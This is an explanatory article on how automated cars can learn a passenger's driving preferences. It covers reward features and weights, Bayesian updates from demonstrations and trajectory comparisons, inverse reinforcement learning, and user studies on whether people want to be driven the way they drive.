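# Learning driving preferences from people: demonstrations, comparisons and richer guidance

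## What does it mean to learn a driving preference?

An automated car can usually complete a journey safely in many ways, and passengers differ in which they prefer. Preference learning for driving is the study of how the car's software can learn what a particular passenger wants from what that passenger does, chooses or says, and then plan its driving to match. People often recognise the behaviour they want when they see it but cannot write down a formula for it. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have the same problem with robot arms and household robots, and the methods come from those fields.

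When a car has to change lanes and another vehicle is coming up from behind in the next lane, the car can speed up and merge ahead of the other vehicle or slow down and merge after it. Both manoeuvres can be safe. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, uses this case to contrast two passengers, one who puts safety far above efficiency and would have the car drop back, and one who values speed and would have it go first. A car that handles each situation in only one way will suit at most one of them. Basu expects over-cautious driving to make people impatient and pushy driving to leave a risk-averse passenger uncomfortable and distrustful.

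Any compromise the designer picks is itself a trade-off, and nothing about the road determines how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth. Copying an expert driver doesn't resolve this, because the expert's trade-off is also a personal preference. Driving preferences also vary, since every driver is different and the same driver is more aggressive, or more attentive, at some times than at others (Sadigh, 2017, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*).

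### Trajectories, features and weights

Software needs a precise definition of a preference to learn one, and the definition usually starts from the trajectory, written ξ, which is a sequence of car states and control inputs over a few seconds. In Basu's simulator, the state consists of the car's two position coordinates, its heading and its speed v, and the inputs are steering and acceleration. The heading changes at a rate equal to v times the steering input, and the speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration input minus a friction term proportional to v. The trajectory also records what the other cars do, since speeding up on an empty road means something different than speeding up in traffic.

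A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, such as speed or distance to other cars, and Φ(ξ) is the vector of all of them, added up over the length of the trajectory. The reward weights w state how much each feature counts for a person. The reward of a trajectory is then the weighted sum

w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … ,

and the car's planner looks for the trajectory with the highest reward. Basu's simulator has seven features:

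- **Lane centre:** a bell-shaped score that falls off as the car strays from the middle of its lane.
- **Road edge:** a penalty that grows towards the edge and stays at its maximum beyond it.
- **Heading:** how well the car lines up with the direction of the road.
- **Other cars:** a bell-shaped measure of closeness, stretched along the other car's direction of travel, so that being just behind a car counts as closer than being the same distance to its side.
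- **Speed:** a score that rises gently towards a maximum speed.
- **Right lane:** a bonus for keeping to the right-hand lane.
- **Reversing:** a penalty for driving backwards.

The sum is linear in the weights, but the features can be as nonlinear as the designer likes, and choosing them takes a good deal of judgement. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) used a road-edge feature in its experiments whose penalty decreased equally with distance on both sides of the edge. A car well off the road therefore scored as well as a car well inside it, and Basu later replaced the formula.

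Avoiding other cars is just one weighted entry in this list, so in principle a large enough weight on speed can outweigh it. Basu and colleagues generated the trajectories for their questions from 19 "plausible" reward functions, after manually removing those that, for instance, rewarded crashing. People's answers can also favor collisions. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes one study participant who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another who mistook some collisions for near-misses and would accept them to keep up speed. On a public road, hard safety limits would have to be separate from the weighted sum, with preferences used only to choose among the trajectories that meet those limits.

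The list can also leave something out. Sadigh warns that a person's true reward may contain a feature the designers missed, or may not be a weighted sum of hand-written features at all. In either case, no number of answers will make the learned reward match the true one. When Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned rewards from real people in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), the rewards were much alike across participants. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues suspected that the choice of features was the reason. They used a small neural network to learn one extra feature for each of 15 licensed drivers, and the richer reward predicted the choices of 14 of them better, by 2% to 21%. The short list had therefore probably been hiding differences between people. In a simulator study that Bıyık ran with Basu,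 participants varied widely in how much they cared about the lane centre and the road edge, but very little in how much they cared about speed and collision avoidance, so where drivers differ is less obvious than the lane-change story suggests.

### Three passengers

Suppose a passenger's driving preference depends on only two features, speed and gap to other cars, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher values better. The passenger is one of three types: defensive, with a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on gap; middling, with 0.5 on each; or hurried, with 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on gap. Before any evidence comes in, each type has a probability of one third. The defensive passenger values a unit of gap as much as four units of speed, and the hurried passenger values a unit of speed as much as four units of gap.

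Now give the car three ways to make its lane change, with invented feature values. The last three columns hold each passenger's reward.

| Trajectory | Speed, gap | Defensive | Middling | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| Merge just behind | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** | 0.65 |
| Merge well behind | 0.30, 0.90 | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Each passenger has a different best trajectory, in bold. Learning the preference means working out which column applies.

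### Why the car keeps a belief

Suppose the passenger sees the first and last of these manoeuvres and picks the merge well behind. The passenger may be defensive, but the middling passenger, who is indifferent between the two, could easily have given the same answer, and the hurried one might have given it after misjudging the clip. In general, many sets of weights fit the same behaviour. Basu mentions an extreme case that has long been a problem for reward learning from demonstrations. If every weight is zero, all trajectories are equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal.

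The software therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the unknown weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each answer:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w).

On the right, P(w) is the belief before the answer, and P(answer | w) is the likelihood, the chance that a person with weights w would have answered this way. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The new belief becomes the starting point for the next answer. A belief also records how much uncertainty remains, and about what, which the software needs to choose a useful next question. With three candidates, the belief is a list of three numbers. Continuous weights on several features can't be listed this way, so Katz and colleagues represent the belief by random samples, drawn more densely where the probability is higher.

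The likelihood calls for a model of how people choose. The standard one, which Basu takes from the psychology of choice, treats people as noisily rational: they tend to pick the option with the higher reward, and they err more often when the options are close. In symbols, the probability of choosing trajectory i from a set is

P(i | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β w·Φ(ξⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. This is the softmax function. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably a person's answers follow their reward. At zero the answers are random, and as β goes to infinity the errors disappear. With two options the formula depends only on β times the difference in reward.

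With β = 5, the defensive passenger in the example gains 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36 from the merge well behind, and so picks it over the merge ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86. The probability is 0.50 for the middling passenger and 0.14 for the hurried one. Multiplying each by the prior of one third and rescaling gives a new belief of 0.57 for defensive, 0.33 for middling and 0.09 for hurried. One answer has made the hurried passenger unlikely and left the probability of the middling one unchanged. With β = 1, the same answer would have moved the belief only to 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27.

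The model's predictions depend heavily on β, which has to be estimated from data. In a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated an average β of 1.6 when people answered plain comparisons, and 5.65 when each comparison came with a follow-up question about the feature that had mattered most. If these values applied to the lane change, the defensive passenger would pick the better manoeuvre 64% of the time at the lower value and 88% at the higher, though this is only a rough illustration because β depends on the units of the features. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so choices alone can be used to determine only the product of the two. Researchers therefore fix the size of the weights by convention and interpret only their proportions. Basu also acknowledges that the softmax is one of several models, and that others allow for specific biases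 in human judgement.

Basu describes the exchange between passenger and car as a two-player game in which both players share the same payoff, the passenger's own reward. Only the passenger knows the weights, and only noisily. The car's moves are questions, which the passenger is assumed to answer without trying to steer the learning. Some other researchers have dropped this assumption.

### What can count as evidence

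Any behaviour can serve as evidence of a person's preferences if someone can write down its likelihood given those preferences. A demonstration is a trajectory the person drives, taken as a sign of what they want. In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and says which they prefer. Richer guidance gives more information than a choice alone, for example when the person says which feature mattered, corrects the car as it moves, or tells it in words what to change.

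Reward weights may also change during a journey. A preference mode is a temporary state, such as cooperative or competitive, with its own reward weights. For example, a passenger may switch from cooperative to competitive after letting another car in and then getting stuck behind it as it drives slowly. Basu's term "reward dynamics" covers the weights of all the modes and the parameters that govern changes between them.

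### How to tell whether the learning worked

In simulation, the researcher chooses the true weights, generates answers from them, and checks how closely the algorithm recovers them. The most common score is the dot product of the true weights and the learned weights, which are taken to be the most probable weights in the belief. With both vectors scaled to length one, the score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Basu and colleagues also tracked the belief's probability for the true weights and its total probability for all weights whose dot product with the true ones exceeded 0.9. Unlike the dot product, these two measures reflect the whole belief rather than only its peak.

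Similar weights do not guarantee similar driving, so the same experiments measured regret. For each of a set of test situations, the researcher finds the best trajectory under the true weights and the best one under the learned weights, and scores both with the true weights:

regret = w_true·Φ(best under w_true) − w_true·Φ(best under w_learned),

averaged over the situations. It is the reward the passenger loses because the car learned imperfectly. The lane change shows how far the two scores can come apart. Confusing the defensive with the middling passenger gives a dot product of 0.86 whichever way round the mistake goes. But a defensive passenger whom the car takes for middling gets the merge just behind and loses 0.13, while a middling passenger whom it takes for defensive gets the merge well behind and loses 0.05. For someone in the back seat regret is the more relevant number, although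 it depends on which situations the researcher chose to test.

With real people, nobody knows the true weights, so neither score can be computed. One substitute is to hold back some of the person's answers and count how many the learned reward predicts, as Katz and colleagues did with a standard set of 75 comparisons. Another is to ask people to judge the driving that the learned reward produces. Basu and colleagues learned two rewards for each of ten participants, each with a different method, and showed each person the resulting trajectories in ten new situations. Participants picked the one they preferred and rated both on whether the car did what they wanted, whether it did what they expected, whether they would like to ride in it, and whether it struck the right balance of safety and efficiency. Such ratings come closest to measuring whether the car drives as the person wants, but these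 participants were watching a small simulated road from above and could not feel the car brake.

### Where the work came from

Later work built on an algorithm that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017. It generated pairs of driving trajectories chosen to narrow the possible weights quickly, and learned from which trajectory people preferred, first in simulation and then in a user study. Basu, at the University of California, Merced, began with the older idea of copying the passenger's own driving. With Anca Dragan of Berkeley and others, Basu found that people want a car that drives more defensively than they do, which made comparisons look more attractive. Basu's 2018 paper added the question of why a person prefers one trajectory to another. In a last project, Basu worked with Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık on preferences that change with the traffic, and Basu's 2019 dissertation combined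 the three strands in a single Bayesian framework. Bıyık's dissertation, three years later, extended the approach to rankings of several trajectories and to sliders that let people indicate how strongly they prefer one to another.

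## Does a person's own driving show how they want to be driven?

Most people who will ride in an automated car can already drive, and recording their driving takes no effort on their part. Logging someone's commute for a month would provide hundreds of demonstrations before they had to answer any questions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods that turns such recordings into reward weights, by searching for weights under which the recorded trajectory would have scored highest. This is the reverse of planning, which searches for the highest-scoring trajectory under given weights.

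### From the trajectory back to the weights

Far too many weights pass this test. Suppose the passenger in the lane-change example, with its three manoeuvres and two features, is now driving and merges well behind. If the two weights add up to one, this manoeuvre is best for any speed weight from 0 to about 0.42. The observation therefore fits both a driver who ignores speed and one who cares about speed almost as much as about the gap. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change which manoeuvre is best, and weights that are all zero fit too.

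More driving would narrow the range if people were consistent, but they aren't. Suppose the same person makes ten such lane changes, merging well behind six times, just behind three times and ahead once. For all ten choices to be optimal, the three manoeuvres must have exactly the same reward, which is only possible if the weights on speed and gap are both zero. A method that assumes perfect drivers would therefore infer zero weights, which can't explain why the person chose one manoeuvre more often than another.

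In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way round this, which was to match features and stop worrying about the true weights. Over the ten lane changes, the driver's features average 0.465 for speed and 0.765 for gap. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, two ways of driving with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A car that reproduces the driver's averages does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even if nobody knows what that standard is. Near misses are cheap as well. Writing Φ̄ for average features,

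|w·Φ̄_car − w·Φ̄_driver| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Φ̄_car − Φ̄_driver‖,

so a small mismatch in features can only cause a small loss of reward.

A real car has far more than three trajectories to choose from, though, and a great many mixtures of them give the same averages. Some are absurd, such as alternating between timid merges and reckless ones. Brian Ziebart and colleagues settled the choice in 2008 with the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions that match the driver's averages, take the most spread-out one, which assumes nothing beyond the match. Solving that problem gives

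P(ξ) ∝ exp(w·Φ(ξ)),

where the weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. This is the softmax model of choice from before, with β absorbed into the weights and the options widened to every trajectory the person could have driven.

To fit the weights, the software starts from a guess, calculates the average features it predicts, and compares them with the driver's. The slope of the average log-likelihood is the difference, Φ̄_driver − Φ̄_predicted. If the driver leaves more room than the model predicts, the software raises the weight on gap, and it repeats the process until the difference disappears. For the ten lane changes, the fitted weights are about 0.53 for speed and 3.52 for gap, which reproduce the split of six, three and one. The single merge ahead is now just an unlikely event. Zero weights also explain the choices poorly now, because they predict each manoeuvre a third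 of the time and make the ten observed choices about seven times less probable than the fitted weights do. When steering and acceleration are continuous, the software can't sum over every possible trajectory, so practical versions use sampling or local approximations.

### The driver's reward and the passenger's

These methods recover a reward that explains how somebody drives. Using that reward to drive them around also assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive, which recordings of their own driving can't test. The maximum-entropy model accounts for random errors, but not for a steady difference between what people do and what they want. If someone follows closely every day but would hate to be driven that way, more data will only increase the model's confidence that they like short gaps.

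How much a passenger loses when the car copies their own driving depends on how far their reward as a passenger is from their reward as a driver. Suppose someone drives in a hurry but prefers a middling style as a passenger. The car merges ahead when it should have merged just behind, and the passenger loses 0.05 of reward. If the same person prefers a defensive style as a passenger, the loss is 0.36, nearly half the reward of the best manoeuvre.

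Unlike a passenger, a driver holds the wheel and knows when the car is about to brake, so we might expect people to want to be driven somewhat differently from how they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, pointed out that earlier work on learning from demonstrations had simply assumed that people want to be driven the way they drive, and set out to test this.

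### Riding with one's own driving in disguise

Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with 14 driving tasks, from merging onto an expressway to parking at the kerb. They used a gaming wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen, and the researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads. In a later session, they rode as passengers through six of the tasks, combined into four, and experienced each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. After each task, they rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

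The researchers did not tell participants that one of the cars was repeating their own drive. In a pilot, people had recognised themselves by their struggles with the simulator's brakes, so the researchers adjusted the brakes and steering, smoothed out the side-to-side wobble on the expressway, replaced the scenery and the traffic cars, and shuffled the order of tasks and styles. To compare styles, they put features such as distance to the car ahead, braking distance and turning speed on a common scale and averaged them into a defensiveness score. About 87% of participants scored between the aggressive and the defensive car.

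Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Across all tasks, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = .012).

The difference between the participants' own driving and the style they chose was significant only on the second and third tasks. In the second, a slow car forced a lane change while another vehicle approached fast in the next lane. The third was a left turn at a traffic light. On the first task, a simpler overtaking manoeuvre, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Several of them had left more room than even the defensive car did. One, who did not know that the car was driving in their own style, remarked that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The difference varied significantly by task (p = .010), so making the car drive like its passenger but more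 gently would not have suited every passenger on every task.

The participants were also poor judges of their own style. Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% misidentified their own driving, and believed and actual style correlated only .40. But between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of the preferred and believed styles correlated .86. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car that drives the way they *think* they drive. However, participants judged preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may instead have enjoyed a ride first and then decided it must have been theirs.

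The study was small, and its authors listed most of its weaknesses. Twelve of the 15 participants were between 18 and 24, and the other three were 30 or 31. The simulator didn't move, which may have dulled their sense of speed. The experiment offered only four styles, so it could show which of those people liked best but not which style they actually wanted. The p-value for the main result is probably too low, because the test treated about 60 choices as separate data points although they came from only 15 people, and anyone who gave two styles the same top rating counted twice.

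### Moving simulators and a real motorway

Later experiments fixed some of these problems. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a full car cabin on a motion platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, and the remaining 32 drove a winding rural road while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. Each then rode the same road with their own steering replayed and with three programmed styles. The passive style cut corners only slightly, accelerated gently and moved well away from oncoming trucks. The "rail" style held the middle of the lane, and the sportive style cut corners and took them hard. The table gives average ratings over dry and rainy drives.

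| Style | Ride comfort (of 10) | Satisfaction (of 10) | Trust in the system (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Rail | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

The passive style scored better than a replay of people's own steering on all three measures, and only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay. The result is limited to steering, because the car controlled the speed even while people drove. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, and a replay reproduces clumsy steering along with deliberate choices. Some of what participants marked down may therefore have been poor simulator driving rather than their preferred style.

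Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had fourteen people drive a simulated highway and then ride in an automated car. Instead of choosing from a short menu, the passengers adjusted settings such as following distance and how hard the car accelerated until they were satisfied. With these settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the lane centre and left larger gaps. The lower speed and larger gaps are better evidence of what people want than the other differences. Smoothness and lane position are weak evidence because a computer controller holds a steadier line than a human whatever its passenger wants.

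The best evidence that people want to be driven as they drive comes from a study on real roads. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, analysed data from 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a 71-kilometre round trip on motorways near Stuttgart. Each drove the route, then travelled it again in the passenger seat of an automated car that drove defensively, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car drove much like 23 of them and more defensively than the other 19. The first group rated it more comfortable, at 2.26 against 1.83 on a scale from −3 to 3. Safety ratings did not depend on the difference in driving style.

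That result gives only limited support for copying a person's own style, because the automated car was always defensive. The people whose style it resembled were therefore the calmer drivers, and no one rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did. The study shows that calm drivers like a calm car and that faster drivers like it somewhat less, but it doesn't test whether a fast driver would enjoy being driven fast. When asked afterwards which style they would want, 26 of the 42 named the defensive automated style, alone or among others, and at least three of them must have been people who drove more aggressively than the automated car.

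Vasile and colleagues also asked participants to drive on the way back as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more aggressive, their usual driving averaged 0.38 and the "desired" driving 0.36, a difference well within chance. Participants may have wanted the car to drive as they do. Or, as Basu and colleagues had suspected, people may find it hard to drive in any style but their own, in which case the instruction doesn't help.

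In the motorway study, participants rated their own driving as sportier when they imagined a passenger describing it than when they described it themselves. This may explain why the driving style people believe they have differs from their actual style. If the same manoeuvre feels more dynamic from the passenger seat, a car has to drive a little more gently than its owner to feel the same.

### How many people want something else?

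Many passengers would be disappointed by a car that copied their own driving, and many by one that always drove defensively. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a system that can imitate a driver and then adjust the imitated style. A neural network learns three numbers that summarise a person's style and uses them to predict their speed, following distance and lane changes, while conventional controllers steer and brake. The researchers also trained the network to predict each person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. This showed them how to shift the three numbers to make the car more aggressive or more cautious while leaving other habits, such as time spent in the left lane, roughly unchanged.

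Twenty-four people rode with the imitation and with both shifted versions in a moving simulator. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version and more than 25% the cautious one. Those who described themselves as fast drivers judged the aggressive version more competent and trustworthy than the imitation, which is evidence against the idea that everybody wants a gentler car. Conscientious people showed the opposite tendency. Participants trusted a car more when it seemed similar to them, but the correlation was only .16, so the very strong link between preference and believed similarity in 2017 may partly reflect that experiment's few options and short interviews. Schrum and colleagues tested only light traffic on a two-lane highway and described their analysis of personality as exploratory.

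Age and trust in the technology may also affect how people want to be driven. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured replays of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster driving. A faithful copy could therefore be too cautious for an older driver whose own driving has slowed. Insurance Journal (2021) reported on research in which most people wanted a car that drove like them but less aggressively, whereas those who already trusted the technology expected something close to their own behaviour. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, both careful and aggressive drivers trusted a careful automated car more than an aggressive one, although the aggressive drivers were less put off by the aggressive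 car.

On balance, the evidence suggests that most people want to be driven more defensively than they drive, though a minority want the opposite and many would find their own style good enough. How much more defensively is much less certain. These experiments lasted a session or two, and Haselberger and colleagues raise the possibility that passengers may come to accept brisker driving once the novelty has gone.

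### Systems that still aim to copy the driver

Despite these doubts, some engineers still treat imitation as the goal. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that users would expect an automated car to drive much as they do, although their system also has a slider for making the car more or less aggressive. In *Human-like decision making for automated vehicles*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use inverse reinforcement learning to make decisions that reflect the passengers' driving style. *Drive My Way* (2026) describes a neural driving system that learns each driver's long-term habits from recordings of real driving and takes spoken-style instructions for short-term changes. In its user studies, people could recognise the result as a particular driver's style.

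Recognition is a reasonable test of imitation but a poor guide to whether the driver would enjoy the ride, since many participants in the 2017 study failed to recognise their own driving and preferred something else. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that researchers working on personalised driver assistance usually measure how closely a model copies manual driving without asking the driver. They consider it unsettled whether people prefer their own driving style, and their system averages the driver's pedal inputs with the car's planned actions.

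### What demonstrations are still good for

A demonstration carries a great deal of information because the driver rejects every other trajectory they could have taken, and on a real road there are an enormous number of these. Somebody who picks one of two clips rejects only one alternative. Basu argues that comparisons are far less informative than demonstrations and can make learning slower when there are many weights to find. The advantage of demonstrations is slight when there are only three manoeuvres to choose from. At β = 5, one demonstration of the merge well behind moves the belief to 0.60 for defensive, 0.31 for middling and 0.10 for hurried, which is close to the result of the single comparison earlier.

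A demonstration shows how a person drives, so it is sensible to use it only as a starting point for learning how they want to be driven. *MAVERIC* starts from an imitation of the person's driving and leaves open how far to move from it, and in which direction. A demonstration can also supply the starting belief for a later round of questions. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), a model built from 22 recorded laps of a handling track informs the preference learning. Either way, later answers should be able to override the weights learned from the demonstration.

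Recordings of many drivers can also supply a set of plausible styles for a passenger to choose from, and the one they choose may be somebody else's. To create the passive style that Haselberger's participants rated above their own steering, the researchers set its parameters at the 15th percentile of drivers they had recorded on real rural roads. Peng and colleagues replayed the driving of one defensive and one aggressive person to 24 others, alongside the driving of a machine-learned controller. The participants found both human styles more comfortable and more natural than the controller's.

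Demonstrations are also the right evidence for predicting what other cars on the road will do, because that depends on how people drive, not on how they like to be driven.

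## What does choosing between two trajectories reveal?

In a comparison, a person watches two short clips of the car as a passenger would, and can judge manoeuvres they would never attempt themselves. Sadigh and colleagues chose comparisons partly because some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, are hard to demonstrate, and partly because people struggle to put a number on how good a trajectory is. Both clips start from the same situation and the other cars move the same way in each, so any difference comes from what the automated car does.

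### One answer, three passengers

Take the defensive, middling and hurried passengers again, each with a prior probability of one third, and set β to 1. Trajectory A is slower than trajectory B by 1 and leaves 2 more gap. (Features add up over the length of a clip, so differences can be larger than 1.) Writing ψ for the difference in features, Φ(A) − Φ(B) = (−1, 2), the softmax gives the chance of choosing A as

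P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

For the defensive passenger, w·ψ is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4. The table shows the results for all three passengers and the belief after either answer.

| Passenger | w·ψ | Chance of choosing A | Belief after A | Belief after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Hurried | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

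Choosing A makes the defensive passenger twice as probable as the hurried one, which is useful but far from conclusive. Choosing B would have changed the belief more because it is the less expected answer.

After choosing A over B, the passenger compares two more trajectories, C and D. C is slower than D by 2 and leaves only 1 more gap, and the passenger chooses D. If people never made mistakes, these two answers would show that the passenger is middling, because a defensive passenger would have chosen A and C, and a hurried one B and D. With β = 1, however, the belief after both answers is 0.38 for the middling passenger and 0.31 for each of the other two, barely different from where it started. With β = 5, the same answers would put the middling passenger at 0.78.

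### Why an answer only tilts the belief

Every possible set of weights can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points for which A and B are equally good satisfy w·ψ = 0. They form a line through the origin if there are two features, or a plane through the origin if there are three or more, and the line or plane is at right angles to ψ. For A and B, the line runs through the points where speed counts twice as much as gap. The defensive and middling passengers are both on the side that favours A, so the answer does little to separate them.

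An error-free answer would rule out every point on the wrong side of this plane. A noisy answer instead multiplies the belief at each point by a factor that depends on the point's distance from the plane. The factor is one half on the plane, rises towards 1 on the side that agrees with the answer, and falls towards 0 on the other. It never reaches 0, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one. The factor changes more steeply across the plane when β is higher or when the two clips differ more.

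The factor is the same for all points equally far from the plane on the same side, so the answer cannot distinguish between them. It gives information about only one direction in the space of weights, and with seven features there are six others. For example, if both clips keep equally close to the lane centre, the answer contains no direct information about how much the passenger cares about that feature. To learn about the other directions, the car has to ask about pairs whose planes lie at different angles, and choosing those pairs well is a separate problem.

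All this assumes that the weights stay the same between questions. Under this model, a passenger whose mood changes with the traffic would look like someone who answers carelessly.

### Sampling the belief

When the weights are continuous, no simple formula describes the belief after a few answers, so the software represents it with random samples. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws these samples by a random walk through the space of weights. The software proposes a random step and calculates how probable the new point is relative to the current one, given the prior and all the answers so far. If the new point is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is only 40% as probable, the walk moves with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays, counting the current point again. Over a long walk, the share of samples in any region approaches that region's probability. Because the method uses only ratios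 of probabilities, the software never has to calculate the constant that makes the belief add up to one.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, drew 1,000 samples in this way, using a version of the walk that adapts its steps to the samples already collected. To fix the scale, they limited the length of the weight vector to one. They used the average of the samples as the learned weights, whereas Basu used the most probable point.

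To speed up the sampling, they also replaced the softmax likelihood with a simpler function, which is min(1, exp(w·ψ)) when the person chooses A. This penalises weights that contradict the answer but gives no extra credit for strong agreement. In the example, the belief after A would be 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25, so the defensive and middling passengers would remain equally likely. The belief is still log-concave, a property Sadigh and colleagues had built into their method, so it has a single peak and the walk can't get stuck on a lower one.

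A walk may still stop before it has explored the whole space, so the usual check is to run several and see whether they agree. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of update in a controller for a simulated car. They ran four walks, which agreed closely.

### Ten people, 150 questions each

Bıyık and Sadigh tried their method on ten people, each of whom answered 150 questions about a simulated car. The reward had four features: staying in lane, speed, heading straight and avoiding other cars. After about 70 answers, the learned weights produced safe and sensible driving. The researchers judged this by eye, in one scenario where the speed was fixed and the software optimised only the steering.

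As in the 2017 study, most participants had similar weights. The exceptions were the two people whose answers had favoured some collisions, and the estimates of their weights were also less certain than the others'.

The study is weak evidence that people want nearly the same thing from a car. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), a longer account of the study, mentions that the researchers told participants to aim for safe and efficient driving. People who follow that instruction will give similar answers even if they would want different things on their own commute. If people do want nearly the same thing, one well-chosen set of weights would suit everybody, and asking each passenger 70 questions is a poor use of their time.

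The same ten people also answered 150 questions about a robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. This time they could choose either basket as the target, and their weights fell into four groups. Some wanted the distant basket but would settle for the near one. Three preferred the near one. Others wanted the distant basket so much that they preferred a long throw that missed to one that landed in the near basket, and the rest were unsure how to judge throws that fell between the two. The method can evidently find differences between people when the task allows different preferences.

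The clips may also have contributed. Katz and colleagues show a question, chosen only for how informative it would be, in which the car either hits another vehicle repeatedly or leaves the road and reverses. A passenger's answer gives little information about how they like to change lanes. Most people also agree that a car should stay on the road and avoid crashes. If the weights on these shared preferences are large, two people's weight vectors can look nearly identical even when their smaller weights differ.

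A better test of whether personalisation is worthwhile would be to predict each person's held-back answers twice, once from their own weights and once from the average weights of everyone else. If the average weights predicted them as well, the car could start from those and save its questions for passengers who turn out to be unusual.

### What hand-made features miss

A short feature list can also make people look alike, as Katz and colleagues suspected. With four hand-made features similar to those in the ten-person study, the best trajectories for 14 of their 15 drivers were almost identical. The other driver had chosen so many clips of the car reversing that the learned trajectory began by backing up.

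The neural network that supplied each driver's extra feature took in the car's sideways position, distance from the other car, heading and speed at each moment, and produced a single number. The researchers added this number, with its own weight, to the weighted sum of hand-made features, and trained the network so that the sum predicted the driver's choices. They used the first 70 of each driver's 100 answers for training and the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. The network has about 600 adjustable numbers, which is a lot to fit to 70 answers, so the result's credibility depends on the separate test of 75 questions.

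The gains on that test ranged from 2% (one or two answers out of 75) to 21%. For most drivers with small gains, the hand-made features already predicted their choices well, and the driver with no gain had the highest starting accuracy. Adding more than one learned feature brought little further improvement.

The learned feature for one driver shows what the original list had left out. It was highest when the car was just to the left of the other vehicle, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. At first the network couldn't distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because the distance is the same either way. A feature based on distance alone therefore can't distinguish merging ahead of a car from merging after it. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the cars were drawing apart, the feature was higher when the car was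 ahead.

With the learned features, the best trajectories varied between drivers, and all but one driver's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. Some of this variation may come from overfitting to quirks in 70 answers, so the better predictions are stronger evidence that the drivers differed.

### Different weights, same answers

Adding features can also make some weights impossible to tell apart. Suppose every clip with one more unit of hard braking also has one more unit of motion sickness. The passenger's choices would then depend only on the sum of the two weights, and no number of questions could separate them. Geometrically, every plane would contain the same line, and the belief would never narrow along it.

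A milder version of this happened to Mo and colleagues. Their controller weighs speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness, and it learns from comparisons between whole drives of up to a minute. The researchers assume that the passenger prefers the drive with the higher average emotion score, rather than asking the passenger to compare the two. In practice, that score would have to come from a system that monitors the occupants. They tested the controller on three simulated passengers at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness.

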